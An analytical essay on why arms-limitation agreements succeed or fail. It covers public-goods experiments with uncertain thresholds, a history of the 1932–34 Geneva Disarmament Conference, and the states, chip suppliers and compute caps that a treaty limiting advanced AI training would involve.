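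People still contribute more when the danger point is unknown than when there is none. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports another experiment with the same chips. Groups contributed 49 chips on average when there was no disaster to avoid, 77 when the danger point was unknown and 151 when it was known. The contributions made when the danger point was unknown were not enough to prevent disaster.

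### Testing the dividing line

With these payoffs, X is 15, cB is 1 and b is 0.05, so the widest range at which full effort can hold is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. To test this prediction, Barrett and Dannenberg ran three more versions, with ranges of 10, 20 and 30 chips around the same average of 150, and compared them with two versions from 2012. Each version had ten groups.

| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups that ruled out disaster | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
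|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none | 77 | 18% |

The sharp drop comes between the second and third rows, where the theory predicts it. In the 145–155 game, holding back one expensive chip saved a player €0.95 and added €1.50 to the average loss. In the 140–160 game, it saved the same amount but added only €0.75 to the average loss. The six groups in the 145–155 game that did not rule out disaster reduced its probability to between 30% and 80%. No group in the 140–160 game contributed enough to reduce it at all.

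Contributions fell less sharply than the theory predicted. Players should have given nothing beyond the dividing line, but they gave an average of almost 12 chips each in the 140–160 game. Trust also declined gradually, with players breaking more pledges at each wider range. The most discouraging result for negotiators is that narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by about half but did not save any group from the loss. Research may achieve very little until it has removed almost all of the uncertainty.

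### When nobody knows the odds

The students above knew that every number in the range was equally likely, but governments rarely know that much about a danger point. Economists call it *ambiguity* when people know neither the outcome nor the odds.

In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) studied this uncertainty with 300 students, who played a game like Milinski's in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and paid in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, players lost 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. For the others, it was somewhere between €0 and €240. Some of these groups knew the odds of each amount, and others did not. In one version, the odds were unknown because a student in another room had set them without knowing what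 they were for.

All ten groups that knew the target reached it. Groups contributed about €100 on average when players knew only the odds, and about €84 when they didn't know the odds either. The evidence for the drop from €100 to €84 is mixed. Simple comparisons of the groups' contributions showed no difference between known and unknown odds that was significant at the 5% level. But a regression that also accounted for the players' proposals and motives showed significantly lower contributions in both versions with unknown odds than in one of the two versions with known odds.

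Part of the first drop reflects a worse situation rather than poor decisions. In the version where every amount was equally likely, the best total for a group was €100, because a player who has already paid in a lot has little left to protect. Those groups averaged €101, so they did about as well as they could have. In the other version with known odds, amounts near €120 were the most likely and the best total was still €120, but the groups averaged only €99.

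Early rounds mattered a great deal when the odds were unknown. In one version, a group that paid €6 in the first round finished with €26, while the group with the highest total, €118, had paid €14 in the first round. Groups that shared the payments unequally also tended to collect less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the first states to join an uncertain limit may influence the others more than if everybody knew the target.

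### Warnings that arrive late

If uncertainty is the problem, an early warning that the danger point is close might solve it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) object that players in the 2014 experiment faced one level of uncertainty and chose only once. A real warning would reach governments that had already failed to cooperate for years, and that habit might be hard to break.

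At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played the ten-round game, this time in dollars. Some groups knew the target was $120, and some knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Others began with the same wide range, but after five rounds an unexpected message narrowed it to either $84–156 or $108–132.

The narrower warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. The wider one had little effect. Groups that received it contributed $109 on average, compared with $101 for groups without a warning. This agrees with the 2014 result that a modest reduction in uncertainty does not help much. The results also suggest that groups can recover from a slow start, at least when only five rounds have passed.

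The danger point may also move, a case that Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) examine in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. This case may be closer to that of weapons, because a new missile or a better defence can change how many missiles are too many.

### From poker chips to weapons

The participants in these experiments were students playing for a few euros, so the results may not hold for governments. Three other differences between the experiments and arms limitation seem to matter more.

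One difference is that players chose how much to contribute, while a state either joins a treaty or stays out. This makes treaties sturdier than the game implies. In the 140–160 game, full effort means 16 chips each. A player who holds back one chip comes out ahead, but a player who holds back all 16 saves €6.20 and loses €12 on average. If players could have given only their full share or nothing, full participation could have held with an uncertainty range of up to about 36 chips, instead of 15.8. (This calculation uses Barrett and Dannenberg's payoffs but is not theirs.) A member that can secretly keep a few extra missiles faces the same temptation as players in the original game, because each small violation hardly changes the odds of crossing the danger point. Inspections that catch small violations would therefore be especially valuable when the danger point is uncertain.

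States also differ in size. Suppose one large state's restraint counts as much as three others', and the required total still has six equally likely values, the highest requiring everyone. If the large state leaves, the chance of failure rises by three in six instead of one in six, and the state loses 5 on average. It would stay if it gave up 2.5 through restraint, though a large state may well give up more. Uncertainty about the required number is probably most harmful among many states of similar size, because each can tell itself that its own choice will make no difference.

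The third difference is repetition. In the ten-round game with an unknown target, Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that purely self-interested players would have contributed about $11 per group, but the groups gave $101. People who can watch one another evidently do much better than the theory predicts. In the one-round games, players could rely only on promises. Arms limitation lies in between, because governments watch one another for years but may see only part of what their rivals are building.

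A more basic doubt is whether arms races have a danger point at all. Orbital debris may have one, but with many weapons each additional one may only make things somewhat worse. Fear of disaster at a particular number could not then hold states together, and knowing more about the danger would not change that. Where a danger point exists, governments may have no agreed way to measure it, as could be the case with advanced AI. They may also suspect that any estimate serves the government that produced it. Barrett and Dannenberg think climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because a number chosen by politicians would not have been credible.

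The effect of one state's departure carries over best from one kind of limit to another. A government is more likely to stay in a limit if leaving would clearly wreck it than if leaving would only slightly raise the odds of disaster. This holds whether the limit covers chips, carbon emissions or missiles, and however severe the disaster would be, unless the loss would be so large that even a small change in the odds matters.

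When the required number of participants is unknown, negotiators can try setting their own. The ten states in the illustration could write a treaty that lapses unless all ten ratify. But, as before, the others might go ahead without a state that refuses, because nine members would still have a five-in-six chance of success, worth 5.8 to each on average. Barrett and Dannenberg prefer remedies that do not depend on the danger point, such as trade restrictions on non-parties, because a state can see what it would lose in trade even when nobody knows how close the disaster is.

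## The World Disarmament Conference of 1932–1934

The most ambitious attempt at a universal arms limit began in Geneva on 2 February 1932. About 60 states took part, according to Time's *Hoover not Outhoovered*, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were then outside the League of Nations. They hoped to limit armies, navies and air forces in one treaty, but the talks had collapsed by June 1934. The delegates never settled how many states a treaty would need. However, the larger governments said, publicly or in private telegrams, what they wanted from others before they would limit their own arms, so one can ask whether any agreement was possible.

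### An old promise and a draft full of blanks

In Article 8 of the League's Covenant of 1919, members recognised that peace required them to reduce their arms "to the lowest point consistent with national safety" and the joint enforcement of international obligations. The Treaty of Versailles of the same year limited Germany to an army of 100,000 long-service volunteers without tanks, military aircraft or submarines. According to the preamble to those clauses, the limits were meant to make possible a general limitation of arms by all nations. Neither text set figures or a date for reductions by any but the defeated states.

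German governments took this as a promise that the others would disarm too, and held that Germany should not stay bound if they did not. French governments stressed the words about safety. In July 1931 France declared that its forces were already at the lowest level its security allowed, and that it could cut them only in return for new security commitments from Britain and the United States. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) traces how far France later moved from that position.

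A preparatory commission worked on a draft treaty for more than four years. The resulting text, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), lists the parties in its tables as A, B, C and D and leaves the limits on soldiers and ships blank. The commission had trouble deciding what to count. It voted 16 to 3, with six abstentions, to limit spending on land weapons, but split nine to nine, with seven abstentions, on whether to limit the weapons directly. Members agreed more easily on an American clause letting a state depart from the treaty when its national security was menaced, which was approved by 23 to 1 according to *Reduction of Armaments*, a press report from Geneva.

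### Plans that asked most of somebody else

André Tardieu, the French war minister, presented a plan before the general debate had started. He wanted international control of civil aviation and an international police force, backed by stronger League promises of mutual help. This was a lot for Britain and the United States to accept, because they did not want to promise help to anyone. Davies found in the French archives that Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, privately thought its central idea unreal and useful mainly for winning over public opinion. The Soviet delegation proposed that every country disarm completely. The General Commission, the conference's main committee, rejected this on 25 February, according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, which summarises the American delegation's telegrams.

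In April the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, proposed abolishing the weapons most useful for attack. In theory, if no state could overrun another's defences, military superiority would be worth less, and a prisoner's dilemma might become an assurance game without any state having to guarantee another's safety. France was the only state to oppose the principle directly, and the General Commission accepted an amended version on 22 April. Three expert commissions then tried to list the offensive weapons but could not agree.

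Governments tended to classify other countries' weapons, rather than their own, as offensive. The United States was ready to abolish tanks, poison gas and mobile guns above 155 mm, but told its delegates to discourage any attempt to treat battleships the same way. It would give up bombers only if submarines were also abolished. Britain wanted to keep bombing for "police" purposes in its empire, which the historian Dick Richardson says made its delegates a laughing stock.

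President Herbert Hoover tried to break the deadlock on 22 June with a plan to cut nearly everything at once. It would have abolished tanks, bombers, large mobile guns and chemical weapons, and cut battleships by a third and cruisers and destroyers by a quarter. Each army would have kept a "police component" and cut the rest of its strength by a third. Hoover based the police component on what Versailles allowed Germany, 100,000 soldiers for about 65 million people. By that ratio France, with about 42 million people, would have kept about 65,000 soldiers, plus an allowance for its colonies, and cut the rest by a third. Germany would have cut no troops, and neither would the United States, whose army was already below the police level, as the White House (1932) pointed out. The same statement made American cuts conditional on acceptance by all other governments.

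Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union supported the plan, and groups of small states approved it in principle. France objected that it offered no security. The Japanese delegation worried that the naval cuts would hurt weaker fleets most, and by 1 July the Americans had indications that Britain was seeking Japan's help in opposing the cuts. On 7 July the British foreign secretary, John Simon, rejected most of Hoover's proposals. Philip Noel-Baker, who assisted the conference's president, later wrote that this rejection killed the plan. The delegates adjourned on 23 July, and Germany walked out because the others had not recognised its equal rights.

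Germany returned to the conference after five powers issued a declaration on 11 December 1932. The Dominion's *Five-Powers Meeting* (1932) lists them as Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States. The declaration set the goal of "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". This wording included both Germany's condition, equality, and France's, security, but did not say which had to come first. The conference reconvened on 31 January 1933, the day after Adolf Hitler became chancellor.

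### The MacDonald plan in figures

In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, filled in many of the blanks. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) gives army figures for continental Europe but not for Britain, and aircraft figures for most countries that had military aeroplanes. Some of these figures are listed below.

| State | Soldiers at home | Soldiers including overseas | Military aeroplanes |
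|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 200,000 | 200,000 | none listed |
| France | 200,000 | 400,000 | 500 |
| Italy | 200,000 | 250,000 | 500 |
| Poland | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| Romania | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150 |
| Czechoslovakia | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Soviet Union | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 |

The treaty would have limited new mobile guns to 105 mm and tanks to 16 tons. States would have had three years to destroy their heavier tanks and any mobile guns above 155 mm. States without military aircraft could not have acquired any, so Germany would have had no air force for the treaty's five years. In return, the treaty would have replaced the Versailles limits on German arms.

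The army figures understate how much Germany stood to gain. Under Versailles its soldiers served for twelve years, so an army of 100,000 took in only about 8,000 new men a year. Most soldiers under the MacDonald plan would serve for eight months, so an army of 200,000 could train up to 300,000 a year, or somewhat fewer allowing for long-serving officers and sergeants. France could train as many, but it had a much smaller population, and from 1935 it would be calling up the small generation born during the First World War.

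The plan offered France little protection in exchange. If a state broke the Kellogg–Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty renouncing war, any five parties, including at least one of seven named powers, could call a conference. The conference's task was only to decide who was responsible. If Germany attacked France, the other five named powers, including Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, would all have had to agree on any conclusion. A state that felt threatened could also suspend most of its obligations, as long as it told the others and explained why.

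France nevertheless accepted the main provisions in June 1933, on condition that inspectors first spend four years checking that all countries kept to the existing limits. Britain and the United States agreed to this in September. Germany left the conference on 14 October and announced that it would also leave the League. Hitler then proposed an army of 300,000 and an air force half the size of France's, both under international supervision. Britain looked for a compromise, but in a note of 17 April 1934 France declared that Germany's military budget had made further negotiation impossible. The conference adjourned for the last time on 11 June, although a committee on the arms trade was still meeting in 1935, as the U.S. Department of State's *The Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments, Geneva* shows.

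### Which conditions could be met together

| State | What it wanted before limiting its own arms |
|---|---|
| France | Promises of military help; by 1933, four years of inspection first |
| Germany | The same rules as everyone else |
| Britain | No new promises to defend anyone in Europe |
| United States | No promise to use force; large cuts in European armies |
| States bordering the Soviet Union | Soviet restraint |

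Some of these conditions named a particular rival. The clearest example is the League's 1925 convention on the arms trade, which never entered into force. It allowed Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland and Romania to suspend key articles for themselves until Russia joined. MacDonald's figures seem to fit the same concern. Those five states together would have had 500,000 soldiers, exactly the Soviet number, though this may be a coincidence.

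The Soviet Union supported Hoover's plan and said it would go further, so the condition its neighbours set does not look impossible to meet. But meeting that condition would not have been enough for Poland, which also bordered Germany.

The Waikato Times' *Disarmament Plans* (1932) reported that Hoover would not reopen the existing naval treaties unless Europe agreed to reduce its armies substantially. The United States also refused to abolish battleships because it considered itself responsible for preventing war from spreading in the Pacific, where Japan had been occupying Manchuria since 1931. French agreement to cut its army could therefore lead to American naval cuts, but only as far as American concerns about Japan allowed.

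The hardest conflict involved France, Germany and Britain. To feel safe, France needed either an army much stronger than Germany's, which German equality ruled out, or a promise of help from strong allies, which British and American policy ruled out. Any two of the three governments could have had what they wanted, but not all three. A British guarantee might have let France accept German equality. Without one, either Germany had to stay unequal or France had to become less safe. Getting more states to join would not have changed this.

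Inspection might have resolved the dispute, because France would have needed less help if it could trust Germany to keep to equal limits. By September 1933, the two countries disagreed mainly about timing. France would accept equality after four years, while Germany wanted it without a trial period.

In April 1932 the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, suggested terms that might have led to an agreement. He wanted to double the German army to 200,000 and halve the length of service, but would keep the existing ban on Germany's offensive weapons if other states gave up such weapons too. MacDonald and the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, thought this could be the basis of a settlement. Tardieu, by then the French prime minister, cancelled his trip to Geneva, citing laryngitis.

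Others besides Tardieu let the chance pass. Hoover told Stimson to stay in Geneva if there was even a remote chance he could be useful, but Stimson replied that the remaining questions were European and left. MacDonald fell ill, Tardieu lost an election, and President Hindenburg dismissed Brüning on 30 May.

Germany made its mildest offer when the French government was least willing to compromise, and Hitler was in power by the time France made its most generous one. The two sides' terms might have been compatible if they had been offered at the same time. This is a guess, because Brüning never had to defend his terms at home and they included nothing for French security.

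### An assurance failure, or a state that would have armed anyway

Two British writers of the 1930s, Major-General Temperley and John Wheeler-Bennett, blamed France for much of the conference's failure. Maurice Vaïsse defended France in *Sécurité d'abord*, arguing that a country invaded twice since 1870 could hardly have acted otherwise. Richardson and Carolyn Kitching put much more of the responsibility on Britain. Davies argues that France made greater concessions than any other great power.

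If governments wanted limits and were held back only by distrust of one another, their demands should have softened when they received reassurance or when the consequences of failure became clearer. France's conduct fits this pattern fairly well. In November 1932 its war minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, proposed militias for all the continental states, with their offensive weapons reserved for an international force. He asked Britain and the United States only for a promise to consult. Paul-Boncour went ahead with the plan despite fierce opposition from the army's chief, General Weygand, which suggests he was sincere.

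Davies measures concessions by how far each government moved, which makes France look more generous because it started with some of the most demanding conditions. The governments' final positions matter more. By September 1933 Britain, the United States and France had agreed on a text, and France had given up both its claim to a guarantee and its permanent superiority over Germany. The conflict among those three, at least, looks resolvable by negotiation.

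Germany is much harder to fit into an assurance game. French intelligence knew before the conference that Germany was training pilots in the Soviet Union and secretly acquiring forbidden weapons. In November 1932, before Hitler took office, the German army approved plans to start expanding the following year. Hitler told his generals on 3 February 1933 that building up the armed forces was his first priority, and a few days later he told the cabinet that rearmament would take precedence for the next four or five years. For his government, arming was probably better whatever the others did. If France had known this, its best reply would have been to stay armed.

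Hitler later offered to limit the German army to 300,000 men. Temperley called this moderate and even generous, but in December 1933 German planners adopted a programme for a peacetime army of about that size. The offer would have given legal cover to roughly what Germany already meant to build in the next few years.

German hostility explains the end of the conference better than it explains the wasted year before it. Brüning's government broke the Versailles rules, but a government that wanted equality and had given up hope of getting it by treaty might have done the same. The four-year trial could have helped distinguish such a government from one planning to arm, which would lose more by waiting under inspection. But it was a poor test, because Kydd's reassuring gestures work only when one type of state will make them and the other will not, and both types might have refused the trial.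 Temperley thought the word "trial" was humiliating enough for any German government to refuse.

The British and American refusal to guarantee French security probably mattered most in 1932. Both countries had promised in 1919 to defend France in return for France giving up a permanent occupation of the Rhineland, but the promise lapsed when the United States Senate failed to approve it. Britain had guaranteed the Franco-German border in the Locarno treaties of 1925, but on 15 December 1931 the British cabinet decided to promise nothing further. Richardson and Kitching conclude that this decision doomed the conference before it started.

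That conclusion goes too far, because from November 1932 France no longer asked Britain or the United States for a guarantee, and the conference still failed. France did drop this demand late. Germany was absent when Paul-Boncour announced the change, and Hitler took office before delegates could discuss it properly. A guarantee in April 1932 might have made Brüning's terms acceptable to France. By 1934, a guarantee would more likely have helped contain Germany than disarm it.

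American policy was consistent. In June 1932 Washington told its delegates not to encourage France to rely on any promise to consult, and in February 1933 the U.S. Department of State told them to keep a European pledge against using force from being extended to other continents. It argued that disarmament itself would protect France better than promises of help. The argument was reasonable if Germany also complied, but France doubted that it would.

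Technical disputes took a lot of time. On 31 May 1932, the day after Brüning's dismissal, the American delegation reported a failure to distinguish tanks from armoured cars. But the conference failed even though MacDonald's draft settled many such questions in a few pages, with limits on calibre, weight and numbers. The disputes also followed national interests closely, as the arguments over battleships and bombers show. They seem to have resulted from disagreement more than they caused it, although the months they took may have mattered because governments in Paris and Berlin changed so quickly.

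A combination of these explanations fits the record best. In 1932 several governments might have accepted limits if they had trusted the others or had reliable allies. From early 1933, Germany, whose participation was indispensable, almost certainly preferred to arm. More trust among the other states could not then have produced a general treaty, though it might have helped them respond to Germany together.

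### How much depended on having everyone there

A universal conference made some of these problems worse. Each additional state could bring in a rival of its own, and delegates tied limits on one kind of weapon to limits on another. In March 1932, the conference stopped work on the major problems to wait for elections in just two countries. Agreement had been easier when fewer states and fewer weapons were involved, as in the five-power naval treaty signed in Washington in 1922.

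The governments at Geneva did try negotiating in smaller groups. Brüning made his offer in private talks with the British and Americans, which produced nothing. Five powers later negotiated the declaration on equality, but it produced a phrase that France and Germany could interpret differently. Excluding fifty smaller states probably would not have removed the conflict among the largest ones, since France would still have faced Germany and Poland would still have bordered the Soviet Union.

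Germany's withdrawal is more informative about membership than the size of the opening session. Nearly all the other states could have signed a treaty without Germany, and for a while they kept working on one. The Manawatu Standard's *League of Nations* (1933) reported that League officials were preparing a revised text of the British draft at the end of October 1933. No treaty followed. A limit with more than fifty members would have been nearly universal on paper, but France would have been reducing its army while Germany enlarged its own. Schelling asked whether to count the states inside a limit or those still armed outside it, and this case fairly clearly supports counting those outside.

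MacDonald's draft left blank the list of states that had to ratify before the treaty took effect, and the delegates never filled it in, so the conference never tested a rule requiring universal ratification. A list that included Germany, France and the Soviet Union could have protected each of them from being bound before the others. But it would not have given Germany a reason to ratify after 1933, or let France know whether Germany was complying once the treaty was in force.

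## Which states a limit on advanced AI would need

At Geneva, more than fifty states could not make up for Germany's withdrawal. A limit on advanced AI would depend even more on particular states, because most countries neither build the most capable AI models nor make the chips used to train them.

### What a limit would count

Companies *train* an AI model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at the tasks it practises on. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Most proposals for an AI limit would cap the FLOP used to train any one model.

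*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a longer draft with the same cap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause a catastrophe if it is built with today's methods. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025, so the leading companies would have to go back to models trained with less compute, much as the Washington treaty made navies scrap ships they already had.

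Governments care about what a model can do, and the computation used to train it is only a rough guide to that. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, still prefer measuring computation to testing for dangerous abilities, because a test cannot find a danger nobody thought to test for. A government can also apply a computation cap before training starts, when there is no model to test.

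Software is very hard to count. A finished model is a file that its owner can easily copy, and a researcher can carry a better training method abroad in their head. Chips are easier to track because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. The usual unit for counting them is the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each draws roughly as much power as an average American home, so a large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images.

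| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |

These are estimates by Scher and colleagues, whose draft would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a monitored facility. The threshold of 16 is a compromise, since a lower one would catch hobbyists and be nearly impossible to enforce, and a higher one would let someone secretly break the cap within months.

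### Who supplies the chips and who builds the models

A supplier state controls something needed to make AI chips and can refuse to sell it. A developer state is home to companies that build the most capable models and has to restrain those companies. The United States is both. The shares below are from 2025.

| What a developer needs | Main source | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | NVIDIA, for the vast majority of AI chips | United States |
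| Advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Several companies | Japan, among others |
| Large AI data centres | Many owners | United States about 75%, China about 15% |
| Leading models | A few companies | United States, with China about six months behind |

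The lithography machines print the smallest circuits onto silicon, and the memory feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Most of the table comes from Scher and colleagues. The data-centre shares come from Pilz and colleagues, who surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers, only part of the world's total. Japan's role is harder to quantify, but Taiwan News describes the country as a central actor in chipmaking equipment.

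A single supplier can sometimes cut off an outsider, because nobody can make a chip without a design, a factory, machines and memory. If Taiwan refused to sell, the outsider would lose most of its supply of new advanced processors, whatever the Netherlands did. A Dutch refusal would take longer to have an effect, because machines already delivered would keep making chips. South Korea could not cut off memory by itself, because the American company Micron also makes it. Restraint, by contrast, requires every developer state to restrain its own companies, unless someone deprives those companies of chips.

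The number of members is nearly useless as a measure of progress, because 150 states that neither make chips nor train leading models could all accept a cap without slowing AI development at all, while six well-chosen governments could slow it a great deal.

However, the supplier states Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each want to become Asia's leading AI hub, according to Taiwan News, and South Korea has announced a $576 billion plan for chipmaking and AI. In 2022 the United States proposed Chip 4, a group with these three governments meant to make chip supplies more secure. Tensions among the members and pressure from China have kept it from achieving much, even though it required far less of them than a limit on AI would.

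Taiwan is also difficult to include legally, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing claims it as part of China. China would find it very hard to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan among the states that must ratify it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

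### Whether a group could do without the United States or China

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but neither country restrained anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are based on how far behind the others were in 2025. The delay could be longer, because followers learn from the leaders' published work and would have to make further advances on their own once they caught up. It could also be shorter if researchers moved from the countries that stopped to those that continued.

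If every state except China accepted a cap and the suppliers refused to sell to China, they could slow Chinese development but almost certainly could not keep it below the cap. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could reach the cap in under three hours. China also makes some of its own AI chips.

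Leaving out the United States looks no better. In theory Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could stop supplying it with new processors, lithography machines and most of its memory, but it would still have most of the world's large AI clusters, which stay useful for a few years, and some chip factories of its own. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military support, so they would be very unlikely to cut off supplies.

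A lasting limit therefore needs both countries and enough suppliers to keep others from taking their place. MIRI adds any country that already has very large numbers of advanced chips, even if it makes neither chips nor leading models. The United Arab Emirates, which has been buying chips for very large data centres, could soon be one.

### How the MIRI draft would bring states in

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit more members, and a technical body under it would track chips and inspect data centres. Preparations would begin with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, which could serve as the kind of stepping stone Schelling described.

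None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's summary sets a number of ratifications. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state would then have to consent, but there might be only two. This would avoid the problem with the test ban treaty, which any of 44 states can block from taking effect. Miotti's draft takes the more traditional approach of opening the treaty to signature by all states from the start.

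Having two members in charge creates a different problem. The council can act only by consensus, so inspectors couldn't make a short-notice visit to a suspicious American site unless the United States agreed, or to a Chinese one unless China did. Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by letting each of the two gather its own intelligence. Any member could also take what the draft calls protective actions against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, from measures such as cyber sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes. That is a frightening way for two nuclear powers to settle a dispute, though the drafters argue that governments would consider force in such a situation even if no agreement mentioned it.

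Other members would have much less say. A training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If the council reached consensus, it could amend the agreement for all members. A company in the Netherlands would need the council's agreement to sell lithography machines, even to another member, so the United States and China could each block sales to the other. India objected to the special status of five powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this agreement would give special status to only two.

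The rule on leaving is unusually strict. A member must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A small state would gain little by leaving on those terms, but nobody could easily make the United States or China comply with them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the two countries permanently shut off each other's chips.

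Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the paper in July 2026 with the same core and caps. In a new introduction, they cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. They still find that governments lack the will for such an agreement.

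### Withholding chips from states that stay outside

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines for making them to non-parties. They would also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made on a process of 28 nanometres or finer. That covers the processors in most phones and laptops, so the restrictions could become a broad trade penalty that extends well beyond AI hardware. Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, although the notes to an earlier draft, published by If Anyone Builds It, mention the option of ending this too.

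In the earlier example of a trade ban, the loss from staying out rose with each new member. With chips, most of that loss comes as soon as a few suppliers have joined. Suppose that each of twenty states would save 1.5 by staying outside a limit, but that four of them control a product worth 2 to each of the others. Once those four have joined and refuse to sell to outsiders, every other state does better to join, even if no one else has. The four are a tipping set in Heal and Kunreuther's sense.

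The four still need a reason to join. If the United States and China were members, refusing to sell to outsiders would cost the suppliers relatively little, because those two countries have about 90% of the computing power in Pilz's survey. The limit itself could cost them much more, because companies buy huge numbers of chips to train ever larger models, and much of that demand would disappear. The draft also lets the council cap the total production of AI chips. Taiwan and South Korea might reasonably ask for compensation, which the draft does not offer.

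Smuggling is the obvious weakness. A hundred thousand smuggled chips would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16. But smuggling may be less of a problem than it has been under American export controls, because the Chinese government had no reason to stop those chips from coming in. If China were a member, it would have a reason, and inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Smugglers could still supply some other country outside the agreement, but the American and Chinese governments would both be watching the supply of chips.

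Chinese production is a bigger worry in the long run. MIRI says that China is trying to copy every step of the supply chain and making slow progress. If China joined an agreement, its factories would come under the same monitoring as everyone else's. If it stayed outside, each year of progress would weaken the threat to withhold chips. The threat would also give China a reason to hurry, as happened at first with South Korea and CFCs. A government that expects to be self-sufficient in five years also has less to lose by leaving an agreement it joins today.

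Withholding chips would have little effect on a state that does not want to train large models. Such a state matters mainly as a place where others might hide a data centre or hire researchers. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring. It proposes that richer members pay much of this cost and give smaller countries access to computing power for approved uses.

### Nobody knows where the danger begins

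The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess. Scher and colleagues chose it because models trained at that scale had not seemed dangerous, and they say that no one can reliably predict what a larger model will do. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 without causing a catastrophe. That record makes it easier for a government to believe that going to 10²⁶ will change little, though it does not show that 10²⁶ is safe.

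This uncertainty works differently from the uncertainty in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where the players had to reach a total together. If a single model could be disastrous, all the states able to build it must restrain themselves, and the only doubt is how many states that is. By the estimates above, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. At 2025 prices they would cost around $31 million, which dozens of governments and many companies could afford. If danger began only at 10²⁸ FLOP, the same four months would take a million chips costing about $31 billion, and very few could pay for that. (These figures leave out buildings, power and staff.)

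The required group could therefore include two developer states or fifty, depending on a number nobody knows. A low cap provides a margin of safety, but it also restricts more companies in more countries, which gives more governments a reason to refuse.

### Why the list may grow

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

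| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | H100s that could do it in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 12 |

After just over two years, a developer could train this model within the cap. After four years, twelve chips would be enough, too few for the draft to require registration. A model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP today would come within the cap in just over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

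All the proposals therefore allow for revision. Parties to Miotti's treaty would review the cap every year, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. Lowering the cap keeps the limit meaningful, but each reduction means monitoring smaller clusters in more countries.

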